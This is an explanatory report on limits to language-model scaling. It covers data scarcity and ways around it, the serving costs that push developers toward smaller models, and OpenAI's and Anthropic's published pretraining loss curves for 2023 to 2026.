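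Kim and colleagues got below that floor by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that larger groups of larger models could reach a loss that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Running a group of models takes more computation than running one, so they also trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the gain.

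Diffusion language models seemed to offer a larger improvement. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in the text, while an ordinary model learns to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new task each time it sees the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, including repeats. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also found that diffusion models do better when text is scarce and compute is abundant, although ordinary models do better at first.

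Much of this advantage disappears when the ordinary models are trained with better settings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 257-million-parameter models of both kinds on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which Xu and colleagues treat as comparable because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to hiding tokens at random, which can also be done when training ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues hid tokens while training strongly regularized ordinary models, the benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

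Other settings chosen for a single pass also work poorly for many passes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches delay overfitting, probably because their noisier updates make memorization harder. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the batch size raised the useful number of passes from 8 to 20. Cutting the documents into different sequences on every pass and changing how the model handles its embeddings raised it to 32.

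These studies are small compared with commercial training:

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 10 million to 8.7 billion | up to 178 billion |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.5 billion to 96 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million in the main tests |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 2.2 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |
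| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million |
| Chai and Xiong | 23 million to 2 billion | 1 billion in the fixed-text tests |
| Min | 153 million to 1.5 billion | 0.33 billion to 3 billion |

The largest corpus in the table is only about a hundredth the size of the text used to train Trinity Large. The larger experiments and several independent research teams support the finding that repeating data a few times does little harm. The fivefold reduction in data needed from regularization and groups of models is much less certain, because Kim and colleagues measured it on a corpus about a millionth the size of the estimated stock.

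### Synthetic text

A developer can also have existing models write new training text. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so models can write text in the quantities that training requires. Much of the synthetic text in pretraining comes from rephrasing, in which a model rewrites web pages to make them clearer or more varied. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. Synthetic tokens made up about 40% of the 20-trillion-token mix from which Trinity Large's training text came.

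Generating synthetic data takes fairly little compute if the model is small. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a model with 7 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a model of that size could generate 8 trillion tokens with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Trinity Large.

The quality of synthetic data is harder to ensure than its quantity. Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost information about human writing, and their text became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, as does checking the output. Automatic checking is easiest in mathematics, programming and games, and much harder for general prose. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples.

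Rephrasing avoids some of this risk because each new text starts from a human one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also trains the generator to be faithful to its source and to produce text that helps the model being trained at its current stage. But a rewritten page can add few facts beyond those in the original page and in the generator's own training data, so it is closer to a better kind of repetition than to new human text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which tested rephrased text on models with up to 8 billion parameters, says that researchers don't yet fully understand when and how synthetic text works.

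### Images, private text and closed websites

Data other than prose can help a language model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. If those tokens were as useful as tokens of web text, adding them would roughly quadruple the raw stock. Training sets that grew 2.4-fold a year would use up the addition in less than two years.

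Private messages and closed social networks contain perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But using them would violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all. Developers could pay people to write more text, but this would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people writing full time could produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

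The stock of public text available to developers can also shrink while the web grows. Many sites now ask AI companies not to crawl them, and some sell access instead. PBS News' *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) described AI companies racing to secure good sources and pay for them. If a quarter of the usable text became unavailable, the compute at which text runs out would fall by 44%, according to the formula above. A licence can reopen a closed site, so this part of the limit depends on price and law.

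### Better text instead of more

A developer can also improve a model by choosing its training text more carefully. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate this source of progress from improvements in models. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained different combinations of the two, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they imply a reduction by a factor of about 44.

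The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later collections start from the whole web, and some filter it with a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. This filtering may favour pages that teach the skills the benchmarks test, so part of the factor of 12 could come from a closer match between the training text and the benchmarks.

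The comparison also leaves out the change from LSTMs to transformers, the largest model improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, because the 2019 recipe already used a transformer. Patel and Han point out that many changes to models are valuable because they make larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure.

Filtering training data may matter less for large models. Mohri and colleagues compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did worst on the unfiltered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it if they trained long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because the documents still showed which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues project that, at about 10³⁰ FLOP, a model trained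 on all 240 trillion tokens would beat one trained on a standard filtered version.

That is 37 times the compute at which the 300-trillion-token stock would run out, so selection should still help in smaller runs. It is less clear how strict the selection should be. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that models with 350 million parameters did better with many passes through a small, carefully chosen set of German texts than with a larger random sample. But in *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best texts got worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had exhausted that small set. Keeping the weaker texts and labelling every text by quality worked better. A strict filter therefore saves compute in a small run but makes the data run out sooner in a large one.

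### Is the shortage one of text or of method?

Part of the data limit is practical, since developers could raise it by licensing text, paying people to write and using private archives. These options are expensive because a tenfold increase in compute still requires about three times as much text.

Most of the need for so much text comes from the training method. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words by the age of 20, less than a ten-thousandth of the text in Llama 3's training set. The comparison is not exact, because people also learn from sight and action and evolution has prepared their brains for language, but it shows that learning a language does not inherently require trillions of words. If the fivefold saving in data that Kim and colleagues estimated applied to the whole stock of text, the compute at which developers would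 run out of text would rise about 27-fold, to 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Most ways of using less text require more compute or time. Groups of models and hidden-token training take extra compute. Smaller batches take extra time because each update has to wait for the one before it. Min projects that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach nearly the lowest possible loss. A developer with too little text could therefore avoid the data limit but still be limited by training time.

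## Why do developers train smaller models than their compute allows?

The compute-optimal rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model. Each parameter adds about two operations for every token the model reads or writes. Large models also write more slowly, because the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory for each new token. A developer that expects many users therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more text, even if it has enough compute for a larger one.

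### Training and serving costs together

Training takes about 6ND operations, and inference takes about 2N per token. If a model handles S tokens before its developer retires it, its lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NS

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model size and number of training tokens that minimize this total for a given loss. Making a model 1% smaller cuts the total by 1%, because both parts contain N. Training it on 1% more tokens raises the total by only 6D/(6D + 2S) percent, because the extra tokens affect only the first part. At the best combination, the developer can't lower the total any further by exchanging parameters for tokens at the same loss. Under the scaling law, that happens when

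α · A/N^α = (1 + S/(3D)) · β · B/D^β

If nobody uses the model, S is zero and the equation is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. If S is three times D, serving takes as much compute as training and the bracket equals 2. The data term must then be smaller relative to the size term, so the optimal model has fewer parameters and trains on more tokens. The equation has no simple general solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically.

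In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about twice as much text. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the costs are:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
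| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 5.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² FLOP | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but makes up the difference after serving about 650 billion tokens. After 2 trillion, it has used about a sixth less compute in total. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues raise this saving to 28% for the same two model sizes.

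The best size depends on how heavily people will use the model. If a model needs to match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and will handle 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend shrinking it only to 6 billion parameters. If it needs to match a 30-billion-parameter model and will handle 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text. Developers have to choose the size before training, so they need to forecast demand.

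Counting operations understates the advantage of a small model, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed when training and 1% when generating text. On that assumption, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that served 2 trillion tokens would cost 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, even though its operation count would be within 1.3% of the lowest for that quality.

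These calculations assume that a small model keeps improving when trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested this with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling in every case, but more slowly than a scaling law fitted to shorter runs would predict. The formula therefore somewhat overestimates the benefit of very long training.

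Meta trained each generation of its small Llama models on more data. The 7-billion-parameter model in the first Llama series trained on 1 trillion tokens, and its Llama 2 successor trained on 2 trillion. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla's. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a 77-billion-parameter model, but running that model would have taken almost ten times as much compute per token.

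Under the corrected scaling law, a compute-optimal model with about 33 billion parameters could match Llama 3 8B's loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But Llama 3 8B uses less compute per token served, so it would make up for its extra training after about 12 trillion tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula overestimates the benefit of long training. Still, a popular model could reach the break-even point quickly, since OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 12 trillion tokens every three months in 2024.

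### Why large models write slowly

A model's parameters pass from high-bandwidth memory to the chip's arithmetic units each time the model produces a token. The next token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to read the parameters again for each step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, begins with a dense model on a single chip and a short text. The time per token is the longer of the time for reading and the time for arithmetic:

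max(pN/M, 2Nb/F)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, M is the chip's memory bandwidth, F is the number of operations the chip performs per second, and b is the batch size, the number of users the chip serves at once.

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB. An Nvidia H100 reads 3.3 TB per second, so reading all the parameters once, as it must for each token, takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to at most about 206 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one user's token takes only 16 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The chip can use that time to serve other users each time it reads the parameters, and up to about 300 users can still get 206 tokens per second each. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.70 with one user and less than a cent with 300.

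Real costs are higher, partly because chips run below their peak speeds and partly because the model also has to read each user's context. A transformer keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation in a KV cache, which it reads again for every new token. Users can share the parameters but not the cache, so larger batches do not reduce this part of the cost.

In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, caches about 360 KB for each token of context. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 36 GB per user. With more than seven such users, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. The cache reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens generated, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token, which cuts this cost to a sixth but requires more arithmetic.

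Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips, speeds up writing because the chips read their shares of the parameters at the same time. But every exchange of results between them causes a delay, even if it carries little data. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, it gives:

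| H100 chips | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond about 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. Hardware of a given type therefore sets a maximum speed for each model, however much the developer spends. For dense models of the usual shape, this maximum varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports best times that fit this rule fairly well: about 4 milliseconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion, and around 30 for 540 billion. Doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% for short texts, because it does not shorten the delays between chips.

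Speculative decoding gets several tokens from each pass of a large model. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all at once, as it would read a prompt. If the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each guess, five guesses yield about 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil calculated that speculative decoding could raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while increasing the cost per token by about 12%.

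A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic more than it reduces the number of parameters the chips must read. For a single user, the chips need to read only the active parameters. But different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. If each token uses a random eighth of the experts, a batch of 32 users needs about 99% of them. Speed therefore depends on the total number of parameters as well as the number of active ones.

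Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through these costs for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 GB, which the rack can in theory read in 0.87 milliseconds. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, each added user makes the rack more efficient until there are about 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With 25,000 tokens of input, this happens at about 130 users. In measurements of a similar model, real systems achieved only about 30% of peak bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per step to other delays.

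### How large a model could developers serve?

According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, about 10 tokens per second was fast enough when people read answers as a model wrote them. But newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 10 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost 17 minutes, but at 80 they would take about two.

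Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, used a target of 80 tokens per second in 2026 to estimate the largest model that developers could serve each year. He assumed that speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. He counted only the time spent reading memory, so real speeds would be lower, perhaps 60 tokens per second.

A model too large for one server or rack can run as a pipeline of several. Nesov assumed that parameters fill half of the memory and users' caches fill the other half. If reading all the memory of one server or rack takes time T, a pass through n of them takes

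(n + 1) · T/2

In each pass, the servers or racks read their parameters one after another, which takes nT/2 in total. Reading the caches adds only T/2 in total, because each server or rack reads just the caches of the users whose tokens are passing through it, about 1/n of the caches it holds.

An H100 server takes about 20 milliseconds to read all its memory. A pipeline of two servers takes 30 milliseconds, while three would take 40 and miss the target. The later H200 has more memory but takes about 30 milliseconds to read it all, so even a pipeline of two would be too slow.

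The final step converts memory into a parameter count. Nesov assumed that each parameter takes half a byte, so a server that uses half its memory for parameters can hold one parameter per byte of total memory. Two H100 servers with 640 GB each can therefore hold about 1.3 trillion parameters, and one H200 server can hold about 1.1 trillion.

To find out how large developers would have wanted their models to be, Nesov estimated their training compute. For 2024 he assumed 32,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of peak speed, which gives 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumed a mixture of experts with an eighth of its parameters active, trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. From C ≈ 6ND, the best model then has about 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total. The same method gives these figures for other years:

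| Year | Hardware | Largest servable model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two H100 servers | 1.3 trillion parameters | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | One H200 server | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2025 | Two GB200 racks | 27 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | One GB300 rack | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |

On these estimates, serving seriously constrained model size in 2024 but stopped doing so when racks of 72 closely linked chips replaced servers with eight. The size limit falls slightly in 2026 because the GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so reading all of its memory takes longer. Adding a second rack would make the pipeline too slow.

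The estimate for 2024 depends heavily on the speed target. At 40 tokens per second instead of 80, a pipeline could include four H200 servers and serve a model with about 4.4 trillion parameters, which is large enough for the compute-optimal model. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, more than Nesov's limit for that year. He attributed this to developers not yet being concerned with long reasoning. The limit would also be half as high if each parameter took one byte instead of the half byte he assumed.

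Critics questioned several of Nesov's other assumptions. Some pointed out that developers can, as DeepSeek does, spread experts across many servers instead of using a pipeline. Nesov replied that slower links between servers would probably make this unattractive for the largest models. Another critic cited evidence that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. If that number were four times as high as Nesov assumed, the compute-optimal models would be half as large.

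A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* asked why anyone should assume that an eighth of the parameters are active when Kimi K2 uses about a thirtieth. Nesov answered that very sparse models need more training text, and that Chinese developers choose them partly because they are short of compute. He considered 240 tokens per active parameter best for such models. At that ratio, and with a thirtieth of the parameters active, the compute-optimal model of 2024 would have had about 11 trillion total parameters, which would have made the serving limit even more restrictive.

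Newer evidence suggests that Nesov's compute figure for 2026, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is too high for at least one leading developer. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By Nesov's formula, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP should have about 3 trillion parameters rather than 10 trillion. One rack could easily hold a model of that size, so memory probably did not keep those models from being larger.

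The best models of 2024 were also much smaller than Nesov's limit for that year. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used speeds and prices to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because prices also include an unknown profit margin, but they suggest that developers were reducing costs long before they reached the largest size they could serve.

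Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could have served even a model with 100 trillion parameters, at 10 to 20 tokens per second and about $3,000 per million tokens. Most customers would have had little reason to pay that much, so the serving limit is practical and depends on how much they value speed and quality.

### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI tested customers' willingness to pay in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compared the model's prices with those of other OpenAI models. The last column shows the price of a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

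| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | $0.75 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 | $0.18 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | $0.03 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described the model as "very large and compute-intensive" and not a replacement for GPT-4o. The company had not decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. It said it had to balance supporting existing models against building new ones.

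In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July because the newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks, cost much less and responded faster. OpenAI's page for GPT-4.5 listed GPT-4.1's input price as $2 per million tokens. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported that individual subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

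OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's parameter count. Nesov guessed that it was close to his estimate of the compute-optimal size for 2025, about 7 trillion parameters, and noted that the model was released before GB200 racks were widely available. A model of that size would have needed a pipeline of five eight-chip servers and could have generated at most 44 tokens per second. These serving constraints may explain part of GPT-4.5's high price, but OpenAI could also have set the price high to limit demand while chips were scarce.

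GPT-4.5's withdrawal shows that a model can be too expensive to keep selling even when its developer can run it. A cheaper model had also caught up with GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so running costs were only part of the problem. Whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as its training compute should have allowed is a separate question about pretraining.

### What makes larger models affordable

Developers can lower the cost of a large model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which means less data to read and faster arithmetic. Erdil calculated the best arrangements for Llama 3 70B on H100s, assuming customers who value speed highly:

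| Bits per parameter | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

Reducing parameters from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost by two thirds. This calculation leaves out the accuracy a model can lose when its parameters are rounded this coarsely. The saving is also hard to repeat, because 4-bit parameters have few bits left to remove.

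In distillation, a developer trains a large model, then trains a smaller one to imitate it, for example on text the large model has written. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. A company can therefore benefit from a large model without serving it to the public, so the models it sells may be much smaller than the largest one it has trained.

Larger linked systems suit mixtures of experts because they supply the memory and bandwidth needed for all the parameters. Erdil found that spreading experts over many chips requires much less communication than splitting every layer among them. Since processing a prompt is mostly arithmetic, a developer can add inactive parameters without greatly increasing the compute needed for long prompts.

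Rising demand works against these savings. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is rough because only the companies know how large their models are. If demand continues to grow faster than capacity, chips will become more valuable for serving users, and developers will have a stronger reason to keep models small.

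### Inference during training

The cost of training with reinforcement learning (RL) includes the cost of inference, because the model has to write its attempts during training. It writes them one token at a time, which is slow for the same reasons that writing responses for users is slow.

Generation takes only a quarter of the operations in RL, about 2N of 8N per token, but it can take much more than a quarter of the time. Erdil estimated that chips reach a three to five times smaller fraction of their peak speed when generating short texts for users than when reading prompts. If training is as efficient as reading prompts, generating the attempts takes 50% to 63% of total chip time. Developers can reduce this share with larger batches because no user is waiting for the attempts. For long attempts, however, the caches' memory use limits the batch size.

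Writing speed also limits how quickly the model can improve, because each round of learning should use attempts from a recent version of the model. Suppose an attempt takes 50,000 tokens and training requires 1,000 rounds. At 80 tokens per second, writing the attempts takes about 10 minutes per round, or about a week in total. A larger model that writes 20 tokens per second would need about a month. Developers can save time by starting new attempts before the previous round has finished, but the model then learns from the output of an older version of itself.

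A developer that plans a long RL stage therefore has reason to choose a smaller model, even if it never intends to sell access to the model. Erdil argues that models shrank after GPT-4 partly because companies had begun to train on synthetic text, and a smaller model can write more of it with the same compute.

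## Did pretraining reach a limit between 2023 and 2025?

With one exception, OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text for almost three years after GPT-4, and by late 2024 some prominent researchers believed that pretraining was near its end. The loss fell steeply in 2026, so the slowdown was not due to a fundamental limit. Serving costs, failed training runs and a shift of effort to reinforcement learning (RL) probably all contributed, but the published evidence does not show how much each one mattered.

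### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported that new large models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

In a conference talk in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until earlier that year, gave the best-known version of the argument. He said pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while text does not: "we have but one internet". He compared text to a fossil fuel and suggested that AI agents, synthetic data and more computation during inference might replace pretraining.

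Readers of these reports could not tell whether a large run had ended with a higher loss than the scaling law predicted, or whether the loss had fallen as predicted but the model's abilities had improved less than its developers had hoped. Outsiders could not check because leading developers kept their models' losses secret.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published losses for 13 models on 22 November 2026, each measured after pretraining only, on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase that it had held out of training. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心.

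| Model | Year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's estimates range from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

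The loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year, but the decline was uneven. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The curve was much flatter in the middle of the period, with the loss falling by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3.

GPT-4.5 is the exception. Its loss was clearly lower than that of o3, which OpenAI released two months later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. A larger model could therefore still reduce the loss in early 2025, during the supposed plateau.

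Whether it reduced the loss by as much as it should have is harder to say. Under the scaling law, going from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂ by scaling alone multiplies the compute by

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/0.178)

where 0.178 is the exponent from the corrected fit to DeepMind's models. Nobody knows the irreducible loss E for OpenAI's code, but it must be below 0.732. Three possible values give very different answers:

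| Assumed E | Compute multiple, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Compute multiple, GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 880 |

Judging by its price, GPT-4.5 probably took much more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-4o. If so, it improved less than the scaling law predicts. The calculation is rough because the exponent comes from far smaller models trained on other text, and OpenAI has not published either model's training compute.

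The last column shows why the fall in 2026 is hard to interpret. If E is 0.6 or lower, OpenAI might have achieved it just by using more compute, since its total computing power had been quadrupling every year, or growing 32-fold in two and a half years. If E is 0.7, better methods must account for most of the fall.

### Could the curve be a measurement artifact?

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4o used a newer one than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz's post raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens raise it even when the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokenizer divided the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 under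 the old one, and the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would actually be an improvement of about 0.05. The same error could explain the later fall only if OpenAI had switched to much shorter tokens in 2026.

Ord also objected that the test text is code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so they could improve on this test without getting better at predicting text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 reasoning models with published parameters. He measured their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which he used. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of those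 models did.

The kind of text can still affect the size of an improvement. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, compares the company's pretraining recipe with those of published models. It reports that Magic's recipe needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro's to reach the same loss on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it needed 47 times less on the code but only 15 times less on the mathematics. OpenAI's curve would probably have a somewhat different slope on other text, but Magic's recipe needed less compute in every comparison.

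OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all their losses together and have little effect on the comparison. The greater risk is that the code is unrepresentative in a way that favors the newer models.

Changes in training can also make loss a misleading measure of ability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. More realistically, a developer might train a model to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, or might format its training text differently from the test text. Most of these changes make a model's loss higher than its abilities would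 suggest, so they could create a false plateau more easily than a false improvement.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses offer a partly independent check, because the company measured different models on different text. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published them on 4 December 2026 in response to OpenAI. Only the shape of their trend can be compared with OpenAI's, not their levels. The losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The loss was still 0.279 for the next two versions of Sonnet, the second of which was released in February 2025. By April 2026 it was 0.250, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November.

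The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to April 2026, then about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, from April to November. Nearly half of the later drop comes from a model that Anthropic has not released. Including unreleased models makes recent progress look faster, because older models entered the curve only when they were released. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 but considers the speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's had been almost flat.

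At two companies, model losses were therefore flat for a stretch in 2024 and early 2025 and lower afterwards. This pattern is unlikely to be purely an artifact. It also suggests that OpenAI's break looks sharp largely because its loss had moved so little before.

Two models can have equal losses because they share the same pretrained model, rather than because a new pretraining run failed to improve on the old one. A developer can put one pretrained model through different later training and release the result under a new name. This would naturally explain why three Sonnets had the same loss, and why OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o. If this is right, parts of both plateaus show only that the developers released no new pretrained model.

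### Why the loss stalled and then fell

Running out of text completely is the least likely cause. Llama 3 used only about a twentieth of the estimated usable stock in 2024, and the internet did not grow enough in the following year to resupply a developer that had run out. But developers may have been short of good text, or of ways to use what they had. Magic's result shows how much room there was for improvement. Magic used about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or $0.5 million worth of chip time, to match a leading published model of 2026 on private code.

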